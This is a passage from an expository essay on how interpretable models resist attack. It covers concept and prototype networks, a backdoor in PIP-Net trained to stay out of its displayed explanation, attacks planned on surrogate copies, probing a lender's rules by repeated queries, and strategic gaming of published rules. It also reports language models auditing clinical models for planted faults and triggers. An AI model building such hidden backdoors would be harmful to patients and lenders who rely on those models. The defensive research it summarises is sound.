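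Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) found something similar for images in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. According to the summary in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), concept models were more accurate than ordinary networks under weak to moderate adversarial attacks, especially if developers trained the concept stage before the final classifier. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that the concepts filter out variation irrelevant to the answer.

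### Attacks on the concepts themselves

Rasheed and colleagues counted only final answers. A concept model also displays its concepts, and an attacker may want to falsify those. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, introduced attacks that erase a concept from the readable layer or add one that the image doesn't show. If a network identifies a bird mostly by its wings, for example, an attacker can change "curved beak" to "straight beak" without changing the predicted species. The user then gets a false reason for a correct answer, and the model would still count as robust if only its answers were evaluated. Sinha and colleagues found existing concept models vulnerable to such attacks, and report that adversarial training was an effective defense.

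In the experiment where switching between concept models recovered some of the accuracy lost to an attack, Hsu and colleagues also measured the concepts. The attack could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 of 255 levels.

| | Correct answers | Correct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Attacked model | 44.0% | 85.6% |
| Other nine models, same images | 61.7% | 90.5% |

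The attacked model was wrong about more than half the animals, although six out of seven of its concepts were still right. If a model used 50 concepts, a user would find about seven errors per animal, up from one in every two animals before the attack. Someone who checks the whole list should notice that, but a few wrong concepts with large weights can be enough to change the answer. The table shows that a concept layer doesn't make a network safe, but it doesn't show whether concepts help or hurt, because Hsu and colleagues didn't attack an ordinary network for comparison.

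Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates the smallest change in the concept layer that changes the model's answer. For a linear last stage, this is roughly the top species' lead in score over the second, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. On 15 bird species, Sridhar reports that a change of 0.46 was enough, which is less than moving a single concept from 0 to 1, and that a special kind of training raised this to over 4,200 with little loss of accuracy. The second figure can't be a real distance in a working model, because each of the 312 concept values lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of values can be at most √312 (about 17.7) apart. If changing the answer required a distance of 4,200, every photograph would get the same answer.

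### The same comparison with opposite results

Zhang and colleagues think the findings conflict because researchers altered different things and measured different things. To separate these differences, they compared an ordinary network with a concept model built on the same kind of encoder, and made all the test images with an image generator. The generator starts from random numbers and has its own concept layer, so they could change a picture gradually by nudging the starting numbers, or switch a concept (such as a wing color) and generate the bird again.

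With random alterations of either kind, the concept model changed its answers about birds more often than the ordinary network did at every strength tested. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference for switching five of the 15 concepts at once was statistically significant. On an easier task with ten classes, neither model changed its answers much.

Another attack searched for the most damaging change to either the starting numbers or the concepts. The concept model was more robust when the attack changed the starting numbers and less robust when it changed the concepts. The second result may be less of a weakness than it sounds, because a bird with a different beak, belly and wings may well belong to a different species, and a model that answers from wing color should respond when the wing color changes.

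Zhang and colleagues also calculated certificates, using a method called *randomized smoothing*. It adds random noise to the input many times (1,000 in this case), runs the network on every noisy version, and gives the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the top two answers get shares p₁ and p₂, then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.1 and these two shares, R is about 0.13. This works for any network, readable or not, but the certificate covers only the noisy majority vote and not the original network. It also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, here 95%, because the shares come from a sample.

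For changes to the starting numbers, the ordinary network generally had the larger certificates on birds, but the concept model had done better against the attack. The rankings can differ because a certificate can understate a model's robustness, while a failed attack can overstate it. Someone who wanted to recommend either model could pick the measure that favors it.

More concepts didn't reliably help either. On the ten-class task, Zhang and colleagues switched many concepts at once and counted how many answers changed. With a list of 27 concepts, the concept model changed 9.3% of its answers and the ordinary network changed 9.4%. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.1% and 2.7%. All these results come from generated images and might differ for real photographs.

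### Recognizing birds by car parts

A more basic problem with prototype networks is that the similarity they display is similarity as computed by the encoder. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* According to Baniecki and Biecek, Hoffmann and colleagues were the first to question whether prototype networks are really interpretable, and they broke one with simple attacks on its input and training data.

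Baniecki and Biecek demonstrated this more vividly by training ProtoViT networks to recognize 200 bird species and then replacing the stored bird patches with patches from photographs of cars. In the simple version, they used car photographs in the training step that picks the patches. In the matched version, they replaced each bird patch in a finished network with the car patch closest to it in the encoder's representation, then retrained the network briefly. They did the same with photographs of bird species outside the 200. The table shows how accurately the networks recognized birds.

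| Encoder | Original bird patches | Other birds, matched | Cars, simple | Cars, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

With the best encoder, car parts worked as well as parts of unfamiliar birds and scored only 1.5 points lower than the original patches. The resulting explanations are absurd. For one photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important reason was that its eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other explanations matched black wings with black car doors, and blue birds with blue car parts.

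This is possible because the encoder has already learned to tell birds apart, and the last stage only needs some fixed points to measure from. Distances to Paris, Oslo and Rome are enough to locate a town in Poland, though none of the three is in Poland. In the same way, similarities to 2,000 car parts can be enough to locate a bird among the encoder's numbers.

The experiment removes a reason for trusting even prototype networks that were built honestly. If a network is almost as accurate with meaningless prototypes, its accuracy is no evidence that its prototypes mean what they seem to mean. Nobody would honestly build a network that explains a bird with a headlight, and anyone who saw that explanation would question it. A match between two patches of brown feathers is harder to question because it looks like a good reason, and people readily accept likenesses they expect to see, but the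 encoder may be responding to something else in both patches.

The substitution works on networks with a training step that ties each prototype to an actual patch. PIP-Net, another prototype network, has no such step, and Baniecki and Biecek consider it safe from this attack, so they gave it a backdoor instead.

### A backdoor that stays out of the explanation

A backdoor in a rule list is a line that anyone can read, like the one approving every debt of exactly 7,777, but in a prototype network it can be in the encoder. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and abnormal from normal bone X-rays. They then trained it further on copies of the images that had a small patch in one corner and were labeled with the opposite diagnosis. In this scenario, the attacker controls the training, as a supplier who sells a finished model to a hospital would.

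A backdoor made this way might be detected, because the network marks the parts of the image that contributed to its answer, and these could include the patch. The researchers therefore added another training objective, which has two versions. In the *disguising* version, the readable layer should stay the same with and without the patch. In the *red herring* version, it may change freely, so the network can display new reasons that support the false diagnosis. The researchers used four different patches and put them in any of the four corners, which makes the backdoor harder to train.

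The table shows how many points of accuracy the networks lost on images without the patch, and the share of images with the patch on which the diagnosis changed.

| Images and encoder | Disguising: points lost | Disguising: diagnosis changed | Red herring: points lost | Red herring: diagnosis changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 2.0 | 87.8% | 0.5 | 89.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 81.6% | 1.2 | 90.5% |
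| Skin, ConvNeXt-T | 0.1 | 91.0% | 0.0 | 97.3% |
| Bones, ResNet-18 | 4.5 | 77.1% | 6.4 | 77.9% |
| Bones, ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 74.6% | 2.7 | 84.5% |
| Bones, ConvNeXt-T | 2.4 | 83.6% | 0.4 | 95.8% |

ConvNeXt-T was the most accurate of the three encoders and also the easiest to attack. On skin lesions it lost almost no accuracy, so a hospital that tested it on ordinary images would not have noticed the attack.

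These figures measure how often the diagnosis changed, not how often the patch stayed out of the explanation. The evidence that it stays out is a set of selected examples and a measure of how far the encoder's numbers moved. In the disguising version, the patch increased this measure by a factor of only 1.3 on average, compared with 26 for the red herring. Baniecki and Biecek show cases where the disguise failed and the network marked the patch as a reason, but they don't report how common these were, so it is unclear how often a doctor could have seen the patch marked.

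Looking through all the prototypes in advance doesn't help much, because the network illustrates each one with patches from ordinary images, none of which contains the trigger. PIP-Net is also supposed to abstain when an image is unlike its training data. Baniecki and Biecek tested this by giving the medical networks photographs of birds. On average, the networks accepted about 65% of the birds as familiar, and they never abstained.

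### What the concept labels change

Baniecki and Biecek suggest using concept models where security matters. A concept model has no stored patches that someone could replace with cars. Its concepts have names, so a doctor can compare them with the image, and any shortcut the network takes at least has to pass through a named concept. They didn't test this argument, and they call for research on backdoors in concept models.

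The argument has some force because the two kinds of network learn their readable layers differently. Training penalizes a concept model whenever it labels a smooth border irregular, so human judgments constrain what the encoder responds to, at least on images like those in the training data. The training data for a prototype network doesn't label which patches are alike. The encoder learns whatever notion of similarity helps to separate the classes, and the prototypes rely on it. If the encoder produces similar numbers for an eye and a headlight, nothing in the training corrects this.

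This would also explain some of the disagreement about concept models. In the music experiment, the ratings shaped the encoder during training, and the model became more robust. Zhang and colleagues added a concept layer to a finished encoder and left the encoder unchanged, so the concepts couldn't have made it less sensitive to irrelevant changes. The robustness gain was inconsistent, and they warn that models trained as a whole may behave differently. The ten models that Hsu and colleagues attacked also share a fixed encoder. But these studies differ in many other ways, and none of them compared attacks on the same concept model trained with a fixed and with an adjustable encoder.

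The constraint is loose even with an adjustable encoder. Concept values are usually fractions, and small differences between them can carry information unrelated to the named concept. An attacker who controls the training could also make the encoder output "regular border" and "symmetric shape" whenever the trigger appears. The last stage would then correctly compute "benign" from false concepts. A doctor who looks at the lesion can catch this if the border is plainly irregular, but in a borderline case the false concepts would seem plausible.

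## What publishing a readable model gives an attacker

A lender can keep a readable rule list private, and a neural network can be unreadable even when its weights are on the internet. The earlier calculations of the smallest lie that gets someone a loan assumed that the attacker has the whole list, so they don't show how much safer the lender would be if it kept the list private.

Anybody can use a published rule list, but most loan applicants could do nothing with a file of network weights. An attacker with some programming skill can still run a standard attack on a published network without understanding it.

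### What answers and reasons give away

An attacker who can only submit applications and see the answers has to do more work, but not much more if the list of rules is short. Suppose he invents applicants with no debts and no late payments, so that only the income rule can refuse them, and guesses that the income limit is between 0 and 128 thousand. He tries 64, then 32, then 16, and by halving the remaining range each time he finds the limit to within a thousand after seven applications. If the lender gives reasons, one refused application is enough, because a reason such as "income under 30" states the exact limit.

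A lender can slow this down by limiting applications per person. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a 2015 Bloomberg story about a man who got around such obstacles. He used 30 SIM cards to study which loans a phone-based lender approved, worked out its rules over several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

### Planning the attack on a copy

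An attacker can also do most of the work on a copy of the target. He trains the copy as an analyst trains a surrogate, on inputs labeled with the target's answers (or with true outcomes, if he has them). He then tries as many alterations as he likes on the copy and submits to the target only one that worked there.

This often works because the copy only has to be roughly right. Suppose the attacker's copy of the loan list puts the debt limit at 42% of income instead of 40%. If borrower A reports a debt just under 42%, he passes the copy's limit but not the lender's. If he reports a debt of 12, or 35% of his income, he passes both, so a somewhat larger lie makes up for the copy's error. An attack on one linear model, such as one the lender has since replaced, carries over well to another if their weights point in similar directions. They probably will if both models were trained on similar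 borrowers, because debt will lower a borrower's score in both.

The argument applies less strictly to large networks and forests, where the most damaging direction differs from one input to the next. Attacks still carry over between quite different models. For example, Demontis and colleagues fooled random forests with images prepared on another kind of model.

### When it helps to hide a defense

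Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider attacks planned on a copy the most realistic kind. Companies can keep their weights secret and limit queries, but neither measure stops someone who submits a single input prepared in advance. The researchers tested nine such attacks on 181 image-recognition models, some with defenses, such as training on attacked images, and others with none.

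The attacks worked better when the copy and the target were both defended or both undefended. In tests on small images in ten classes, attacks planned on undefended copies raised the average error of undefended targets from 6% to 77%, but that of defended targets only from 12% to 15%. Attacks planned on a typical defended copy raised the error to 27% for undefended targets and 21% for defended ones. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target has a defense, which gives the defender a reason to keep that secret.

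Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which each side chooses between a defended and an undefended model. The table gives the target's error under one of the attacks on ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes. The attacker wants a high error and the defender a low one.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended copy | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended copy | 34.84% | 36.41% |

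A defender who has to announce its choice does best with the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended copy, and the error is 36.41%. If the defender keeps its choice secret, it can use the undefended model at random 21.53% of the time. The expected error is then

0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 = 36.07%

against an undefended copy, and it is also 36.07% against a defended one. Secrecy saves the defender about a third of a percentage point.

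It helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on the small images. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, and their numbers support this, but the effect is tiny.

It also depends on their assumption that a defender who discloses anything must always use the same model. The calculation above holds even if the attacker knows the 21.53%, so a defender could publish these odds and lose nothing, as long as the individual draws stay secret.

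They also found, more importantly in practice, that attacks on defended targets do more damage when planned on defended copies. Earlier tests had planned attacks only on undefended copies. On the small images, the best of those attacks raised the defended targets' error by 4.6 points, while the best attack planned on a defended copy raised it by 17.2 points. The strength of the copy's defense hardly mattered, so an attacker who assumes that the target has some defense can use almost any defended model he finds online. None of these results measures how much an attacker gains when a whole model is published, because publishing it reveals far more than whether it has a defense.

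### True reasons that reveal little

A lender that keeps its model secret may still have to explain its refusals, because US law entitles rejected applicants for credit to specific reasons. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, worry that lenders will avoid readable models because giving true reasons would let competitors copy the models. They propose giving each person a true reason that applies to as few other people as possible.

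For example, a lender using the loan list refuses borrower C because C's income is under 30. An attacker who sees that reason learns that the lender refuses everyone with an income under 30. The lender could instead give the reason as "income under 30, debt under 25% of income, and at least three late payments". This is also true in the sense that the lender refuses everyone who fits that description. If 200 of 1,000 past applicants had incomes under 30 but only six fit the longer description, the attacker learns the lender's answer for six applicants instead of 200.

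In general, the reason has to include every condition of at least one refusal rule that the applicant meets. The lender then adds a limited number of other conditions that are true of the applicant, chosen so that the fewest past applicants fit the full reason. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, but optimization software usually needs only seconds. Adding one condition at a time usually takes less than a tenth of a second. If a reason already given to someone else also fits the new applicant, the lender repeats it, which reveals nothing new.

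Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit data sets with 480 to 10,459 records, and let the attacker make 2,000 queries. The most effective queries were usually those just outside the last reason given. If that reason included an income of at most $5,000, for example, the attacker tried $5,001. The attacker's copy also refused anybody who fitted a reason he had already collected.

On the two larger data sets, the padded reasons generally left the attacker with a worse copy than the plain rules did, even after all 2,000 queries. Sometimes the copy was hardly better than one made without any reasons. The benefit was less clear on the smallest data set. Zhong and colleagues plot the copy's error against the number of queries but don't give a single figure for how many more queries the attacker needs. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries can always make a good copy, with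 or without reasons.

They also compared their reasons with LIME's. On the largest data set, about 20% of the applicants the model would approve fit a description that LIME had given as a reason for refusal. For the padded reasons, this figure is zero by design. But attackers can use true reasons directly, and in some tests the padded reasons protected the model slightly less well than LIME's after the first 1,000 queries.

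This protection can harm the applicant. Borrower C might clear the late payments, apply again and be refused again, because only income mattered. Zhong and colleagues say that they don't aim to tell people how to get a different decision, since this would reveal which features the model uses. The lender deliberately adds redundant conditions to the rule list, which are normally a defect because they make the list misleading.

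### Applicants who know the rules

A published rule also changes the behavior of ordinary people, including those who break no law. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who learn this can fill the attic with unread books.

In their model, the lender publishes a rule f, where f(x) is 1 if it approves an applicant with features x and −1 if it refuses. The applicant can change x to y at a cost of c(x, y), and picks the y that maximizes

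f(y) − c(x, y).

Approval is worth 2 more to an applicant than refusal, so an applicant whom the rule would refuse changes her features only if she can get approved with a change that costs less than 2. The lender wants its decision after these changes to be right for the applicant's original features.

Suppose a loan is worth 2,000 to each applicant, and every 1,000 of debt hidden costs the applicant 500 in forged papers and the risk of getting caught. Applicants can't change anything else on the form. They then gain by hiding any amount under 4,000. Borrower A has to hide 1,400, which costs 700, so A lies and gets the loan. Borrower B would have to hide 10,000, which would cost 5,000, so B doesn't lie. With A approved, the list is right about three of the five borrowers.

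A lender that expects this can set the limit at 40% of income minus 4 thousand. A's income is 34, so A's limit drops from 13.6 to 9.6. Meeting that limit would cost A 2.7, more than the loan is worth. D and E still qualify without lying, so the lender is again right about four of the five, as it would be if nobody lied.

The stricter limit is hard on honest applicants. Someone with an income of 34 and a debt of 12 deserves a loan under the original rule, but now has to hide 2.4 thousand of debt to get one, at a cost of 1.2. If she refuses to lie, she is denied the loan. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost to deserving applicants of getting approved. A lender that considers only its own accuracy will ignore this cost.

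Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn nearly optimal rules when costs have a simple form, as in this example. With general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes. The lender also has to know the costs, at least roughly. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, simulating the spammers' responses, and it did better than a standard classifier even with rough cost estimates and little gaming.

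### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested the idea on 1,557 people in Nairobi, with an app that recorded how they used their phones, as the apps of phone-based lenders do. Regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they offered people rewards of up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week for using their phones as a high earner would, for example. A weighted sum of at most three kinds of phone use determined each payment.

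The researchers first had to find out how easily people change their habits, so for several weeks they paid participants for single behaviors, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. People changed their outgoing messages more easily than incoming ones, and their texts more easily than their calls. The researchers assumed that changing a behavior by an amount d costs ½cd², where c is larger for behaviors that are harder to change. A person who earns b per unit then does best to change the behavior by b/c.

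An ordinary rule is fitted to past behavior x. A manipulation-aware rule is fitted to x + b/c, the behavior the researchers expect once people know the weight b. The ordinary rule for income deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. With c at 0.035, that should lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The manipulation-aware rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which should reduce the number sent by about three.

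The researchers then randomly assigned participants to ordinary or aware rules, and told only some of them how the rule worked. The rest knew only what kind of person they should resemble. According to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, those who saw the rule got it in plain words, such as 5 shillings more for every 10 calls, with sliders to calculate their payment. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in the payments across all the traits the researchers tried to predict.

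| | Secret rule | Disclosed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the ordinary rules 23% worse. The disclosed manipulation-aware rules were 9.3% worse than the secret ordinary rules and 11% worse than the secret manipulation-aware rules. Anticipating manipulation therefore removed more than half of the loss from disclosure. For the income rule alone, the difference between the two disclosed versions could easily be due to chance.

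Participants who didn't know the rule were poor at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the direction that paid more, compared with 75.4% for those who knew it. But the experiment's conditions favored secrecy, since participants had only a week with each challenge, and nobody got a secret challenge after seeing the rule for the same trait. A lender that uses one rule for years gives people like the man with the SIM cards much more time to work it out.

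The rules also predicted poorly even without gaming. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so the income rule was barely better than paying everyone the same amount. The percentages might be quite different for a lender whose model predicts well, or for a loan worth much more than $10.

Participants in the experiment found it harder to manipulate complicated features, such as how much the length of their calls varied, than simple ones, such as the average length. This suggests that features that are easy to explain may also be easier to fake. The experiment doesn't compare readable models with black boxes, though, because both kinds of rule were short and linear.

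### Gaming a feature and improving it

Suppose borrower A pays back 1.4 thousand of the debt instead of hiding it. The lender sees the same form in both cases, but A is now probably a safer borrower. Publishing the rule would then have done some good. An earlier version of the Kenyan paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), makes the same point about exams, which may lead students to study and learn.

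Hardt and colleagues don't make this distinction in their model. They judge every answer by the applicant's original features, so they count A's repayment as gaming. The form doesn't show the distinction either. If A repays the bank with money from a brother, the recorded debt has fallen but the risk hasn't. The distinction depends on whether the feature affects repayment or is only correlated with it. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone in Nairobi better able to repay, so disclosing the phone rules could only make them less accurate. A lender whose rules use debts and late payments has more to gain from publishing those rules, at least if it can check the figures.

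### Secrecy and outside audits

People who want models published reply that secrecy only delays attackers but shuts out auditors permanently. The Kenyan results suggest that secrecy does delay attackers, but Hardt and colleagues point out that a secret rule can leak and that outsiders can often learn it from its decisions.

Many companies rely on keeping a rule secret and retraining it whenever people work it out. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining in a case they designed to make manipulation very damaging. The ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next retraining raised it to about 4,200 again, because the rule kept returning to the features people had stopped faking. The aware rule's error stayed at about 7. Retraining did much better in simulations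 based on the Kenyan data, where it came close to the aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse again.

The claim about auditors is partly right. A lender can show its list to an auditor who promises not to pass it on, so secrecy doesn't rule out every audit. But it does rule out checks by applicants and journalists, who may get the wrong answer if they try anyway, as ProPublica may have done with COMPAS. Padded reasons would make this worse. If a lender adds "aged 20 or under" to reasons for refusal that depend only on income, anyone who collects refusal letters may conclude that the lender discriminates by age. Zhong and colleagues designed the method to hide which features the model uses, but outside auditors want to know what those features are.

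Sharing a rule with a few insiders isn't necessarily safe either. Colombia disclosed the rule for its social programs to local officials, and Björkegren and colleagues cite research that found manipulation worth 7% of the national health and social security budget afterwards. The officials had a reason to bend the rule, and the public couldn't check their work.

Before publishing its rule, a lender can estimate how much disclosure would increase its error. Using data from the weeks when they paid for single behaviors, Björkegren and colleagues predicted that disclosing the aware rules would increase the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they later measured. For the ordinary rules, they predicted an error of $7.78 under disclosure but measured $4.64. At least in this experiment, a lender relying on the prediction would have greatly overestimated the damage from publishing an ordinary rule.

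## Whether people notice manipulation in a model they can read

People who want lenders to publish their rules assume that readers will recognize a bad rule when they see it. The best-known evidence for this comes from medicine and concerns an accident in the data, not an attack.

### The asthma graph

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a rule-learning program found that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than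 other patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of this prediction, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalized additive model to data on 14,199 patients from the project. The model has 46 graphs for single features and 10 for pairs, and its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The graph for asthma shows a lower risk for patients who have it. A doctor looking at the graph only has to know that asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia to see that something is wrong. Accuracy on test patients couldn't have exposed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive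 care.

The graph is also easy to edit, and editing it doesn't change the other graphs. The model adds the contributions from all the graphs to a constant to get a risk score s, then converts s to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If having asthma contributes −0.3 and everything else adds up to −2, the predicted risk is 9.1%. If the doctor deletes the asthma graph, the risk rises to 11.9%, and if she redraws it so that asthma contributes +0.3, the risk rises to 15.4%.

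Two more graphs looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients get treated earlier too. Nobody in the original project had recognized either pattern, although the project had readable models of its own. (Those models may not have contained the patterns.)

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for this kind of editing, which a physician on the team used on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of 96°F. The physician removed the peak because there is no physiological reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, and also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F that might have led doctors to think very feverish children were healthier than they were. But nobody had planted these faults, so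 there is no way to know how many others the physician missed. Seven data scientists also tried the tool, but only to test how easy it was to use, so their trial doesn't show whether it helps people find faults.

An editing tool also makes it easy to tamper with a model. This one records every edit, but the record helps only if somebody reads it.

### Overpriced apartments

The doctors were looking for problems, but most people who use a model are trying to make a decision and may not look for faults at all. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested such users in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, but some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions.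 In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight, and both versions gave the same rounded prices for almost all the apartments.

The two-feature model added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. This works for ordinary apartments but fails for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, where the bathrooms alone add over a million dollars. The researchers included such an apartment to see who would correct the model's price.

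| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Who corrected the price more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | people who didn't see the weights |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | people who didn't see the weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | participants first gave their own estimate, without the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | half got a warning about unusual apartments | without the warning, people who didn't see the weights; with it, no clear difference |

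Showing people the weights made them worse at correcting the error. The effect was modest. Judging by the test statistics, it was a little over a third of the usual spread between participants in the fourth experiment. The first two experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who had no model estimated its price better than those who had one.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its prices. But they didn't follow those prices more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to trust the model.

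Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's price before giving their own, so those who understood the model may have anchored on a price that was too high. The fourth experiment left out that guess and the difference remained, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The difference disappeared when participants saw a one-line warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

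The participants were laypeople, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the model. The researchers, however, found the fault by reading the model. They report that they designed the strange apartments after seeing how much weight it put on bathrooms, and that this would have been harder with a black box. Visible weights may therefore help an auditor who studies them, but hinder a clerk who has them on screen all day.

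### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of image models with 50 people each. They compared two prototype networks (ProtoPNet and ProtoTree) with BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and with Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions that influenced an ordinary network. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right.

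| Explanation | Believed when right | Believed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. If half of all predictions were wrong, they would have judged 60% of cases correctly with ProtoPNet and 52% with ProtoTree, compared with 50% by guessing.

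In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the right one. When the network's own answer was right, they picked correctly 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, which explains an ordinary black box, but only 55% with ProtoPNet and 34% with ProtoTree, which are designed to be readable. Guessing gets 25%. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly, so they understood how trees work. But their judgments of which image patches looked alike had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's.

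*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that these studies asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts and hid the networks' similarity scores. The participants also weren't bird experts, and the researchers left out species names so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. An ornithologist who knows that a species never has a red crest could reject an explanation that these participants had no reason to doubt. But even an expert would have trouble detecting a backdoor like Baniecki and Biecek's, which they kept out of the displayed reasons.

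Participants still wanted explanations, although the explanations did little to help them notice errors. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Language models as auditors

An auditor with dozens of graphs to read could also give the job to a language model. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) tested whether language models can read the graphs of additive models. GPT-3.5 read 3 of 75 values correctly and GPT-4 read 64. GPT-4 could also summarize a whole pneumonia model. Current language models are far more capable, so reading the graphs is probably no longer the main obstacle.

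In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model can find planted faults. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, including logistic regressions, additive models, boosted trees and neural networks, and made three faulty copies of each. One copy predicted too low a risk for some group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in risk at some value, such as a certain age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without being told which were faulty. It had no access to the models' internals but could query them with any patient it made up.

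Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits. It found the faults in all 12 black boxes and in 11 of the 12 readable models. The three failures were all on the remaining model, a logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the weakest effect they reversed. Auditors don't need a readable model to find faults like these. They may not need a language model either, since a script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 faults. But Liu and Yang knew what kinds of faults to look for when they wrote the script, and the instructions to Astra also named the three kinds.

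False alarms were a bigger problem. Astra reported 1,132 problems in total, and 60% of those that Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the reports that failed described real but small irregularities. Astra reported the most problems in additive models, 22.5 per audit, because their graphs move in steps. In the audits that found the planted fault, Astra almost always listed it first. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, so an auditor can't conclude from a report that somebody has tampered with the model.

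Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, came closer to testing whether reading a model reveals poisoning, because they planted the faults through the training data. They trained small neural networks to check requests for radiotherapy plans against four rules. Some training sets contained a shortcut that hid one of the rules, others shifted a dose limit by 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose), and others contained a hidden trigger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got only the written protocol and each network's weights, with no tools or data. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 faulty networks, including all 15 with a shortcut or a shifted limit but only one of the other three, which presumably had the trigger.

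These networks had at most 4,801 weights, but a person still couldn't have read them. The language model also had the protocol, which specified what each rule should have been. An earlier study of small clinical networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), found that language models with a calculator did equally well whether or not they could see the weights.

Reading a model should have a clearer advantage over querying it when the manipulation is a trigger. Someone who can only query the lender's model could still find the rule that approves applicants with a debt of exactly 7,777 by trying every whole number up to 100,000. If the trigger combined an exact debt with an exact income from the same range, they would have to try up to ten billion combinations, while someone reading a rule list would still need to spot only one strange line.

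### What makes a fault noticeable

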